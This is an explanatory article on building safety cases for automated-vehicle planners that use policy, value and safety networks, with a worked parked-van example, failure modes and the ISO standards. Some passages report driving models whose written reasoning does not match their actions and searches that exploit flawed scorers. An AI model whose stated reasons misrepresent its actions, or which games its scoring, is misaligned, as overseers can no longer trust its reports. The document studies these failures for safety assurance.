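# Safety Cases for Vehicle Planners with Learned Neural Components

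## Vehicle planners, their learned parts and the safety case

A vehicle planner is the part of an automated vehicle that chooses the next manoeuvre and the path and speed for carrying it out. It uses an estimate of the surroundings to decide, for example, whether to overtake, when to pull out and how fast to pass a row of parked cars. For a long time, engineers wrote planners by hand, as rules and formulas for scoring the options. Many current vehicles use neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples, for some or all of the planning.

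A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, sets out the robotaxi company Waymo's approach. It describes a formal account of how a company determines that its vehicle is safe enough for public roads without a human driver. The account covers the system, the methods used to develop it, the metrics for validating it and the results. It must also show that the company's criteria for "safe enough" are sufficient and that its way of measuring against them is credible. All of this is harder when the component that chooses the manoeuvre is learned rather than written by hand.

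### One planning cycle

Perception software turns the readings of cameras, radars and lidars (laser scanners) into a scene, which lists nearby road users and objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates how the scene will change over the next few seconds, often with more than one possible future for each road user, since a cyclist near a junction may turn or ride on. The planner then generates candidate trajectories (paths with a speed at every point), compares them and picks one. Control software converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. By then the scene is slightly out of date, so the cycle repeats several times a second, and the vehicle drives only the first stretch of each trajectory before a new one replaces it. At ten cycles a second, a car moving at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) covers 1.2 metres per cycle. A single good choice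 therefore proves little about a planner, because the safety of a drive depends on the combined effect of many choices.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, distinguished driving functions by time scale. "Operational" functions, such as braking for a sudden hazard, took place over milliseconds, and "tactical" functions, such as lane choice and overtaking, over seconds. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) dropped the time scales and defines both by their content. Tactical functions now include perceiving the surroundings and planning, deciding and executing manoeuvres. Most of a planner's work is tactical in this sense.

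Learned components can enter the cycle in several places. A policy network proposes actions or trajectories, or assigns them probabilities. A value network estimates how well the drive will go from a given state or after a given action. A safety network estimates the danger of a state, action or trajectory, for example its collision probability. Some planners contain only one such network inside otherwise conventional code. In an end-to-end system, by contrast, one trained model maps sensor data to a trajectory or to control commands, and perception, prediction and planning may be distinguishable only as stages inside the model. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers the newest type, vision-language-action models, which combine camera images and language to produce driving actions.

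*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of end-to-end driving systems, concludes that a practical system will probably need mechanisms that constrain or monitor the learned planner while it runs, and that engineers can add them without giving up end-to-end learning.

### Where the system may drive, and what happens when it cannot

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or scheduling the trip.

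An ADS usually does this only within an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its developer designed it for. The European Commission mentions environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. A robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of one city with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day or night, when there is no snow. The safety argument is also limited to the ODD, because evidence from dry streets doesn't support claims about icy ones.

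When something breaks or the vehicle leaves its ODD, a fallback takes over. At Level 3, a person may have to perform the fallback, after a warning of at least several seconds. At Level 4, the level of a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, the ADS must be able to perform it alone. SAE International treats driving and fallback as distinct functions and notes that a system may be able to perform one but not the other, so a safety case needs an argument for each. In work on learned planners, "fallback" also covers the response when a monitor overrides the planner, even though nothing has broken and the vehicle is still inside its ODD.

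A fallback aims for a mitigated risk condition (MRC), a stable and usually stopped state. SAE's example is a Level 4 vehicle in a city centre that suffers a failure, switches on its hazard flashers, parks on the shoulder and summons help. SAE and the older European text call this state a "minimal risk condition". The newer wording comes from United Nations rule-making, where, according to the document tracker GlobalAutoRegs, one amendment replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The change is sensible, because a car stopped in a live traffic lane has reduced its risk but is still far from the minimum. Under proposed UN guidance, which the same site summarises in *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. It could stop in the lane, on the shoulder, beyond the next motorway exit or in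 the nearest parking spot.

### The parked van

Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 12 m/s along a city street. A van stopped at the kerb may be hiding a pedestrian who could step into the lane 30 metres ahead of the taxi. The sensors detect nobody. The figures that follow are invented for illustration.

Suppose the taxi needs half a second to detect a person and build up brake pressure, and then slows at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance at speed *v* is 0.5*v* + *v*²/12, which gives 18 metres at 12 m/s and 9.3 metres at 8 m/s. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, a taxi travelling at 8 m/s stops with 2.7 metres to spare. At 12 m/s, it travels 6 metres before it starts to slow, brakes over the remaining 6, and hits the pedestrian at about 8.5 m/s, or 31 km/h. To avoid this collision, the taxi has to slow down before the pedestrian is visible.

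The policy network proposes five manoeuvres. The value network scores each from 0 to 1 for progress, comfort and general good driving, and the safety network estimates the probability of a collision.

| Manoeuvre | Policy probability | Value score | Estimated collisions per 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 12 m/s and lane position | 0.45 | 0.81 | 4 |
| Keep 12 m/s, move 0.8 m away from the van | 0.28 | 0.84 | 2 |
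| Slow to 8 m/s, keep lane position | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| Slow to 8 m/s, move 0.8 m away from the van | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| Stop before the van | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.1 |

Tolerable figures in real driving would have to be far smaller, because a taxi passes many parked vans in a week. The planner in this example discards every manoeuvre with an estimate above 1 in 1,000 and chooses the one with the best value score from the rest. It therefore slows to 8 m/s and moves away from the van, although the policy network gave that option a probability of only 0.09.

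A checker, a separate program with no learned parts, then tests the chosen trajectory against fixed limits, such as clearance to the van, clearance to oncoming traffic and room left for braking. If the trajectory fails, the fallback applies the brakes. The planner can resume once the road is clear. If the trip cannot continue, the taxi proceeds to a minimal risk condition (MRC).

If the safety network had estimated 0.9 collisions per 1,000 passes for the second manoeuvre instead of 2, that manoeuvre would have passed the filter and been chosen for its higher value, and the taxi would have driven past the van at full speed. An error of little more than a factor of two in one network changes the outcome, and only the checker could still catch it.

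Regulators already test a similar case at lower speed. In automated valet parking, which the European Commission limits to 30 km/h, the vehicle must avoid moving objects that cross its path, including objects initially hidden from it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The taxi's developer would have to write a safety case to persuade a sceptical outsider that the van is not a problem. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) breaks a safety case into claims about the system, evidence such as analyses, inspections and tests, and the argument that connects them. Whoever writes the case divides each claim into smaller ones until evidence can directly support each of the smallest. The framework's top claim is that the automated driver is safe enough to operate in its ODD.

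Many safety engineers draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which a claim is a "goal", the reasoning step is a "strategy" and an item of evidence is a "solution". One branch for the parked van, as text, could run:

- G1 (goal): Within its ODD, the robotaxi passes parked vehicles without unreasonable risk to pedestrians hidden behind them.
- S1 (strategy): Argue separately for each kind of vehicle that can hide a pedestrian.
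- G2 (goal): When the robotaxi passes a parked van, the probability that it hits a pedestrian stays below the acceptance criterion.
- Sn1 (solution): Results of simulated van passes in which pedestrians step out at varied distances and speeds.

The acceptance criterion is the threshold that the claim must meet. A complete case would state it as a number or a precise condition, include sibling goals for buses and lorries, and provide far more evidence for each goal.

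The weak step in this branch is the inference from Sn1 to G2. Simulated passes make the claim more credible but cannot prove it. Wagner and Carlan note that safety arguments are usually inductive, meaning that the premises give some grounds for the conclusion. They call an argument valid if its premises, if true, would give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are in fact true. If no pedestrian in the simulator ever runs, the argument for G2 may be valid but unsound.

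One remedy is to write such doubts into the safety case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), from the University of Warwick, builds on Assurance 2.0, a method that records counterarguments, or "defeaters", alongside the claims they challenge, and uses an end-to-end driving system as its case study. "Simulated pedestrians never run" would be a defeater of G2, and the developer would have to answer it or accept a weaker claim. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) tries to quantify the doubt by computing confidence values over a GSN argument for a neural network in a valet-parking system. These values can be no better than the judgements behind them, but computing them requires the developer to state those judgements.

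Safety cases are much older than automated driving. Wagner and Carlan trace them to the British chemical industry, where a rule they date to 1989 required sites with major accident hazards to produce a written report arguing how they had dealt with those hazards. Britain's nuclear operators were already writing comparable documents. The offshore oil and gas industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform fire of 1988, which killed 167 people, and the railways did so in the 1990s.

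The people who write a checklist decide in advance which measures make a system safe, and the developer shows that each is in place. This works well for mature technology. A checklist for the taxi might include automatic emergency braking, and the taxi would meet that item whether it was travelling at 12 m/s or 8 m/s. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the braking is enough at that speed with that view past the van. But the developer also chooses the argument, and can leave out anything they did not think of. UL 4600, an American standard for safety cases, guards against such omissions with prompts of the kind "Have you considered this?" Outside scrutiny should also help. A United Nations forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems in June 2026, and according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), future approvals will depend increasingly on assessment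 of the safety case, among other things.

### Why a trained planner strains ordinary software assurance

In conventional assurance of safety-critical software, engineers write requirements, programmers write code to meet them, reviewers trace the code back to the requirements, and testers run it until they have exercised every branch.

The safety argument for a trained planner is weak from its first step, because nobody has a complete specification of good driving. The European Commission counts "choosing the proper speed" among the tactical functions, but that does not settle what speed is proper beside a van near a school on a wet evening. Developers train networks on examples largely because they cannot write such rules out in full. They can still specify parts of the behaviour, such as never leaving the road or keeping a minimum clearance, and a checker can enforce those parts. But a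 network may satisfy every written requirement and still drive badly in a situation that the requirements do not cover.

Learned components are also hard to inspect. A reviewer can read the program that runs the network, but it consists mostly of multiplication and addition. The behaviour depends on the weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training, and none of them corresponds to a rule such as "slow down near parked vans". Code coverage, the usual measure of how thoroughly software has been tested, is also of little use, because a single pass through a typical network executes nearly all of its code. Mathematical proof could in principle replace inspection, but for large driving networks, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* finds formal verification much less developed than benchmark testing, and most public papers report better scores or added safeguards without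 any guarantee.

Testing is also difficult because a planner's output changes its next input. If the taxi moves 0.8 metres away from the van, its cameras see further round the front corner and may pick up the pedestrian earlier. If it slows, the pedestrian may take this as an invitation to cross. If it holds a slightly odd line for a few cycles, it can end up in a position that the planner's training examples never contained, where the planner's next choice is less reliable than its last. A developer who replays a recorded drive and compares the planner's choices with the human driver's will see none of these effects, because the recording shows only what the cameras saw from the human driver's path.

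## How policy, value and safety networks work in a planning loop, and how each fails

In the parked-van example, the planner scored five manoeuvres once and picked one. Sometimes it has to plan further ahead. A lorry in the left lane may have to slow down now to reach an exit on the right a kilometre later, but a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead will count the slowing as a loss. Tree search tries out sequences of manoeuvres in a model of the traffic before the vehicle commits to the first manoeuvre.

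### Tree search guided by networks

The root of the search tree is the current traffic scene. Each branch is an action, such as a lane change, and leads to a scene that the traffic model predicts. The number of branches multiplies at each level, so no computer could try them all. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, used a policy network to pick promising branches and a value network to evaluate the positions they led to. *Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making* (Hoel, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2019) adapted this method to motorway driving, with a planner that runs up to 2,000 rounds of search for each decision.

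A round begins with selection. The program walks down the tree from the root, and in each scene *s* it takes the action *a* with the highest score under the PUCT formula:

*U*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(*N*(*s*) + 1) / (*N*(*s*, *a*) + 1)

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average result so far of taking action *a* in scene *s*, scaled so that the best possible result is 1. *P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the policy network assigns to the action. *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N*(*s*) is the total for all actions in that scene. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores; Hoel and colleagues used 0.1. The first term favours actions that have turned out well. The second favours actions that the policy network rates highly, but it shrinks as the search tries them more often.

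Expansion begins when the walk reaches the edge of the tree. The traffic model predicts the next scene, the program adds it to the tree, and the policy network assigns probabilities to the actions available there. The value network then evaluates the new scene by estimating how well the drive will go from there, so the program doesn't have to simulate the rest. In backup, the last step, the program carries this estimate back along the path to the root, adds the rewards collected on the way, and updates *Q* and *N* for every action on the path. When the rounds run out, the vehicle performs the action at the root with the most visits, which is a better guide than the highest average because a high average may rest on two or three lucky tries.

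Hoel and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated 12-metre lorry that started in the leftmost of four lanes, with about 20 cars around it and an exit on the right 1,000 metres ahead. After training, the lorry reached the exit in all 100 test drives. Search without the networks reached it in 70% of the drives, and the policy network without search in 14%. In one scene the lorry had to slow down and then cross behind the other cars, and only the network-guided search found this manoeuvre.

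The conditions were favourable, though, because the search predicted the other cars with the same driver model that controlled them in the simulation. Before the search began, hand-written rules also removed every action that would cause a collision, so the networks never had to learn to avoid collisions.

A real vehicle also has much less time to plan. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner from the robotaxi developer Motional that must produce a new plan every 100 milliseconds. With a learned policy used throughout the search, each decision took about 912 milliseconds. Replacing that policy with a simple car-following formula cut the time to about 10 milliseconds. The tree search now only supplies 100 candidate trajectories, and a network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving picks the most humanlike. In 268 miles of automated driving in Las Vegas, the safety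 driver took over for safety reasons about once every 18 miles, compared with once every 8 miles for tree search without the learned scorer. The tree search chose only the vehicle's speed along its lane, so both figures are weak evidence about steering around a van.

### Generating candidates and scoring them

Many recent planners have no search tree. A generator proposes a set of trajectories, a learned scorer grades each one, and the vehicle follows the trajectory with the highest grade. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the common approach of the strongest end-to-end planners. The generator is a policy network and the scorer is a value network. If the scorer also estimates collisions, it also serves as a safety network.

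Some planners choose from a fixed "vocabulary" of trajectories, which developers build by grouping recorded human drives. Others generate new trajectories for each scene. In *SparseDriveV2*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that denser fixed vocabularies work better. Enlarging one from 1,024 to 16,384 trajectories raised the planner's score from 85.0 to 87.4 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that grades plans on recorded scenes. They then combined 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles to get about 262,000 candidates, and used a quick first round of scoring to discard most of them.

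The generator and the scorer usually learn from different sources. In *PlanWAM* (2026), the generator learns from human drives, and for each scene the training adjusts only the candidate closest to what the driver did, so the others can differ. The scorer learns from a simulator that grades every candidate on collisions, time to collision, staying on the road, driving in the right direction, progress and comfort. Early scorers measured the distance to the human driver's trajectory, according to *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025). Simulator grades are an improvement, because a trajectory can differ from the driver's and still be good. But if nobody stepped out from behind the van in the recorded scene, a simulator that replays the scene will give the 12 m/s pass a perfect collision score and a higher progress score than a slower pass.

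### End-to-end and vision-language-action planners

An end-to-end system may contain a generator and a scorer, or it may produce a single trajectory with no visible alternatives. Vanhoucke's *Foundation models For autonomous driving* presents EMMA, a Waymo model built on Google's Gemini. EMMA takes camera images, a route command such as "turn left" and the vehicle's recent motion, and outputs the points the vehicle should drive through.

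Vision-language-action models are similar, but can also write out their reasoning. The first ones produced the trajectory as text, one piece at a time. *Think Densely, Act Sparsely* (2026) describes how later designs added a separate decoder for the trajectory, such as a diffusion model, which refines random noise into a smooth path. All these designs are difficult to review because the policy, value and safety roles may share the same weights. The reviewer may have no table of five manoeuvres to inspect, and when the taxi passes the van too fast, it is hard to tell which role failed.

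The written reasoning is a poor substitute for that table. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) replaced the reasoning of two vision-language-action models with instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate. The trajectories hardly changed as long as the model still had its camera images or its record of recent motion. A model that outputs "slowing for the parked van" may therefore be slowing for some other reason, or not slowing at all.

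### A safe manoeuvre missing from the list

A policy network can fail by leaving out the manoeuvre the vehicle needs. In tree search, a low probability can have this effect even when the manoeuvre is formally available. Suppose the search keeps choosing to pass the van at full speed, and an untried manoeuvre starts with a *Q* 0.1 lower. With *c* = 0.1, the search will try it only when *P* · √(*N* + 1) exceeds about 1, which takes roughly 1/*P*² rounds. Slowing to 8 m/s and moving away from the van has a probability of 0.09, so the search first tries it after about 120 rounds. With a probability of 0.001, that would take about a million rounds, so a search of 2,000 rounds would never try it. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that AlphaZero's visit counts tend towards a compromise between the value estimates and the policy network's probabilities, so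 the policy network also influences the final choice.

In a generate-and-score planner, the scorer can only rank the trajectories it receives, so the planner cannot choose one that the generator left out. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) finds that a competent generator's proposals tend to cluster in a narrow region. If most drivers in the training data passed parked vans at 12 m/s, the taxi's generator may propose only slight variations on passing at 12 m/s. A good safety network would reject them all, and the taxi would have to brake hard in front of the car behind it, even though it could have slowed gently.

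Tomov and colleagues saw something similar in an earlier Motional planner, which drew its candidates from a fixed pattern of speeds. Most candidates didn't suit the scene, and sometimes none did. When the team added a filter to remove unsafe trajectories, it often left too few for smooth driving. In 64 miles on the road, the version without the filter averaged one safety takeover every 1.4 miles. That is a short distance, and safety drivers sometimes step in when no collision would have followed.

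Developers can add more candidates, or put a few fixed braking trajectories on every list. The useful evidence is how often the list contains at least one acceptable trajectory, especially in scenes where the right response is unusual. An average driving score will hide the cases where the list has none, because in most scenes the usual response is fine.

### Why the winning score is too high

More candidates make a different failure worse. Every value estimate contains some error, and the planner picks the candidate with the highest estimate, so it favours candidates whose value is overestimated, even if the estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analysed this effect in business decisions.

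Suppose five candidates are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation *s*. On average, the highest of the five estimates will be too high by about 1.16*s*, and the highest of fifty would be too high by about 2.25*s*. If the candidates are equally good, this makes the forecast too optimistic but doesn't make the choice worse. If they differ, the errors can also lead the planner to choose a worse candidate.

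Suppose slowing for the van has a true value of 0.76, passing at 12 m/s has a true value of 0.70, and *s* is 0.05. With one candidate of each kind, the planner slows about four times in five. If the generator instead proposes one candidate that slows and fifty slightly different fast passes, the highest-scoring fast pass will score about 0.81 on average, and the taxi will usually take it. The effect is smaller in practice because nearly identical trajectories get nearly identical scores, so their errors are not independent. Even so, a generator that copies human habits and a scorer with modest errors can together produce a choice that neither would produce alone.

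Xu and colleagues showed how bad this can get by using the scorer as the target of a search. The search samples 64 trajectories near the planner's first choice, keeps the eight with the highest scores, samples again around those, and repeats. On a difficult set of NAVSIM scenes, a planner called DrivoR scored 54.6 without the search. The search raised this to 56.3 when it used DrivoR's own scorer, which had learned to grade freely generated trajectories. With a scorer that had learned only from a fixed vocabulary, the result fell to 24.7 because the search found trajectories that the scorer rated highly but the benchmark rated badly.

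These errors are systematic, unlike the random ones in the calculation above, and they grow as the search moves away from the training examples. Even with DrivoR's scorer, results in tests on another planner peaked after five rounds of search and then declined. The earlier result of 24.7 recovered to 54.2 when the program stopped the search as soon as the scorer's confidence fell and accepted a new trajectory only if the original planner's scorer also preferred it.

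A developer who tests a scorer on a fixed list of trajectories will miss the problem. The vocabulary-trained scorers looked strong in that kind of test. The developer should instead compare predicted and actual results for the trajectories the planner selects.

### Dangers missing from the data

A safety network has to learn about collisions, but drivers rarely have them. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) names this problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a car hits a pedestrian once in every ten million times it passes a parked van. A log of one million passes then has a 90% chance of containing no such collision. If it contains none, a network that rates every pass as perfectly safe will fit the log without error.

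Developers commonly make up for the missing crashes by training on near misses, such as moments when two road users are within a second or two of colliding, or by adding simulated crashes. *Real-time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk* (2018), which used simulated crashes, notes that near misses help only if they correlate with real collisions and cover the same kinds of event. The hidden pedestrian is hard to cover with near misses because the sensors never see a person who stays on the pavement behind the van, so the log records no near miss. Simulated crashes can fill this gap, but only for pedestrians that somebody thought to simulate.

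Selection also causes problems for the safety filter. Suppose the true figure for a fast pass is 2 collisions per 1,000 passes, twice the planner's limit, and the network's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The estimate for one fast pass then has about a 16% chance of falling below the limit. If the generator proposes five fast passes and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one estimate falls below the limit is 58%, and with fifty it is close to certain. An error rate measured on individual trajectories is therefore a poor guide to how well the filter protects the vehicle.

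### Errors learned from human drivers

Imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce what human drivers did, has two well-known weaknesses. The first is compounding error. Suppose a policy network makes a mistake with probability ε in each planning cycle, as measured on scenes that human drivers reached, and each bad cycle costs at most 1. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the total cost over *T* cycles is only guaranteed to stay within ε*T*², rather than the roughly ε*T* that would apply if mistakes did not affect later cycles. The bound is quadratic because one mistake can take the vehicle outside its training examples, and every later cycle may then go wrong. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this to the learner's inability to recover after a mistake.

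Passing the van takes about five seconds, or 50 cycles. With ε at 0.001, the linear formula gives 0.05 bad cycles and the quadratic formula gives 2.5. The quadratic result is an upper limit, not a prediction of how a typical planner will behave. If errors compound, the taxi might drift a little closer to the van in each cycle.

The usual remedy is to let the network drive and have an expert label the scenes it reaches. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) explains that this brings the bound back to a multiple of *T*, provided that a single mistake is never too hard to correct. That condition is reasonable on a wide empty road, but a mistake made beside a van with a pedestrian behind it may be impossible to correct. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some systems with continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially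 with the horizon.

Repeated small errors also occur in current planners. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a released planner to imitate drivers in a new city, then fine-tuned it with a reward for the quality of each whole trajectory. Its score on recorded scenes rose from 0.698 for the original to 0.809. When the planner drove in simulation, so that its own choices determined its next position, collisions rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The reward was insensitive to a small speed error in the first part of each trajectory, the only part the vehicle drives, so the planner repeated the error in every cycle. When the researchers fed the planner's own speed back into its training and tied the first part of each plan to human speed changes, its success rate reached 95.2%, compared with 82.2% for the original.

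The second weakness is causal confusion, a term from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). A network may learn to act on something that accompanies the driver's decision but doesn't cause it. Most often, the network relies on the driver's previous action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. In Zhu and colleagues' planner, the acceleration input already reflected the human driver's braking, and the network learned to slow down in response to that input, regardless of what was on the road. To correct this, they set the acceleration input to zero in half of the training samples and added noise to it in the rest.

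In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied a case very similar to the parked van by placing stationary obstacles in the lane of a simulated car driven by Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model. The planned trajectory ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of samples. A simple decoder could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal signals, so the model had encoded it. But the planned speed depended mostly on the car's recent speed. Removing the record of the car's recent speed changed the plan's forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

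Even with replanning, adding a stopped vehicle to 24 reconstructed scenes raised front collisions from about one drive in four to about four in five, although gentle braking would have been enough at the relevant moments. Supplying the obstacle's exact position and steering the trajectory generator away from it, without retraining, reduced the 58.1% to 14.5%. The model could brake, but information about the obstacle had too little influence on the plan.

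On ordinary recorded drives, the same model's plans ran into an object in only 2.5% of samples, because most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb and no braking was necessary. A recording can also hide the fault. If the human driver slowed to 8 m/s for the van, the planner reads 8 m/s from its speed history, plans to continue at that speed, and appears to have responded to the van. In the taxi, the history reads 12 m/s, so the planner would plan to continue at 12 m/s. A better test is to edit the van out of the camera images and rerun the model with everything else unchanged. If the plan stays the same, the van wasn't the reason for it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) applies this test to objects that a model cites as reasons.

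### Rewards that leave something out

A value network can also be accurate and still cause bad driving if the reward it learned to predict omits something important. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for driving and found flaws in nearly all of them.

The reward in Tomov and colleagues' tree search penalizes the vehicle for driving below the speed limit and for hitting anything it has detected or predicted in its lane. That is reasonable for lane following, which was the task. But the reward has no term for a person who might be behind a van, so a taxi using it would be penalized for slowing to 8 m/s and gain nothing. More training data would not fix this, because the value network would only get better at predicting a reward that omits this risk.

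Some omissions concern timing. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one standard driving score checks a trajectory only at three and five seconds, so a planner trained on it can let the path drift between those points. At 12 m/s, the taxi takes 2.5 seconds to reach the spot where the pedestrian may appear, so it could swerve towards the van and be back in position before the first check. The same work trains with checks every second instead.

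Training a planner to copy an expert has the same problem, because imitation is also an objective, and Vanhoucke warns that an incomplete objective can produce safety hazards. To find omissions, a developer can write down pairs of drives that any competent person would rank in the same order, such as a slow and a fast pass of the van, and check that the reward ranks them that way too.

The table lists the failures, with the evidence that would expose each one.

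| Network | Role | Failure | Consequence for the vehicle | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Proposes manoeuvres | Omits the safe manoeuvre or gives it a tiny probability | Passes the van at 12 m/s, or brakes hard because every candidate is unsafe | Share of scenes whose candidate list includes an acceptable trajectory |
| Policy network trained by imitation | Reproduces human driving | Compounding error | Drifts towards the van and into positions absent from the training data | Simulated drives in which the planner's own choices set its next position, including starts from poor positions |
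| Policy network or end-to-end system | Turns sensor data and recent motion into a plan | Causal confusion | Holds its speed because it was already driving at that speed | Paired tests that change only the van or only the speed history |
| Value network | Ranks candidates | Overestimation by selection | Prefers a fast pass whose score is too high by chance or for lack of training examples | Predicted against actual results for selected trajectories, with varying numbers of candidates |
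| Value network | Predicts future reward | Reward omits a danger | Slowing costs points and earns none | Pairs of drives with an obvious ranking, scored by the reward |
| Safety network | Estimates collision probability | Misses rare dangers | The fast pass gets through the filter | Simulated crashes kept out of training, and error rates for the trajectories that pass the filter |

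## What the ISO and UL standards ask of a learned planner

A value network can overrate a fast pass of the van even when nothing in the taxi has broken and the computer does its arithmetic correctly, because the error comes from the network's training. ISO 26262, the oldest of the main vehicle safety standards, covers parts that break and designs that contain mistakes. Standards bodies have since published several more documents to cover harm from other causes. All of these standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

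### ISO 26262: harm from faults

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means avoiding harm from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. The developer lists the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rates each one for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, reflects how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, reflects how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm.

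Together the ratings determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. If no rating is zero, the level follows from their sum: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower sums, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. Suppose the hazard is that the taxi passes parked vehicles too fast to stop for a pedestrian. The pedestrian could die (S3), the taxi passes parked vehicles on nearly every trip (E4), and nobody is at the wheel to brake (C3). The sum is 10, so the hazard gets ASIL D.

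The ASIL determines how strict the developer's design, review and testing must be, and how often the hardware may fail. At ASIL D, the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours of operation. This target does not limit how often a network may be wrong, so the computer that runs the value network could meet it even if the network overrated a manoeuvre every day.

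ASIL decomposition lets a developer split a demanding requirement between two redundant elements. An ASIL D requirement can become two at B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at quality management (QM). The split into D and QM is attractive for a learned planner because the checker must then meet the full ASIL D requirement, while the networks need only QM. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, expect that the measures available for a single learned component might achieve something like QM, or an initial level of integrity, which is too low for most safety-critical uses.

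The split is valid only if each element can meet the original requirement by itself and the two are independent. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* therefore covers both decomposition and the analysis of dependent failures. A taxi can easily violate both conditions. A checker that measures braking room only to objects the sensors have detected cannot enforce a safe speed past a hidden pedestrian, so it does not meet the requirement by itself. And if the checker and the networks both get the van's position from the same perception software, they are not independent, because both fail when that software misses the van.

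Decomposition also doesn't close the gap in the standard's scope. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system works when it has no faults. A memory error that changes the score of the fast pass from 0.70 to 0.84 is a fault under ISO 26262, but a score of 0.84 produced by training usually isn't. A reviewer could try to call it a design fault, but would need a written requirement that the score violates, and nobody has specified the proper speed for passing every van.

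The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and its software part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), remains in force after a review in 2024. A third edition is being prepared. Twelve-week ballots on the drafts of Part 8 and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* opened on 14 October 2026, so they run until early January 2027. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) listed artificial intelligence among the topics that needed updating and expected publication in 2027. But the draft scopes still exclude nominal performance, so the new edition will probably still leave the manoeuvre that the planner rates too highly to other standards.

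### ISO 21448: harm without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It addresses hazards that arise because a working system is not good enough for the situation. This "functional insufficiency" may be in the specification, such as a reward with no term for people the sensors cannot see, or in performance, such as a value network that assigns too high a value to a fast pass. A "triggering condition" is a circumstance, such as a tall van at the kerb, that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour.

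The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, shown here with examples for the taxi.

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: the taxi passes a low parked car and can see over it | Area 4: an unusual trailer at the kerb, which nobody considered and the taxi handles well |
| Hazardous | Area 2: a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the taxi is doing 12 m/s | Area 3: the value network overrates fast passes when a van's rear doors are open, and nobody has noticed |

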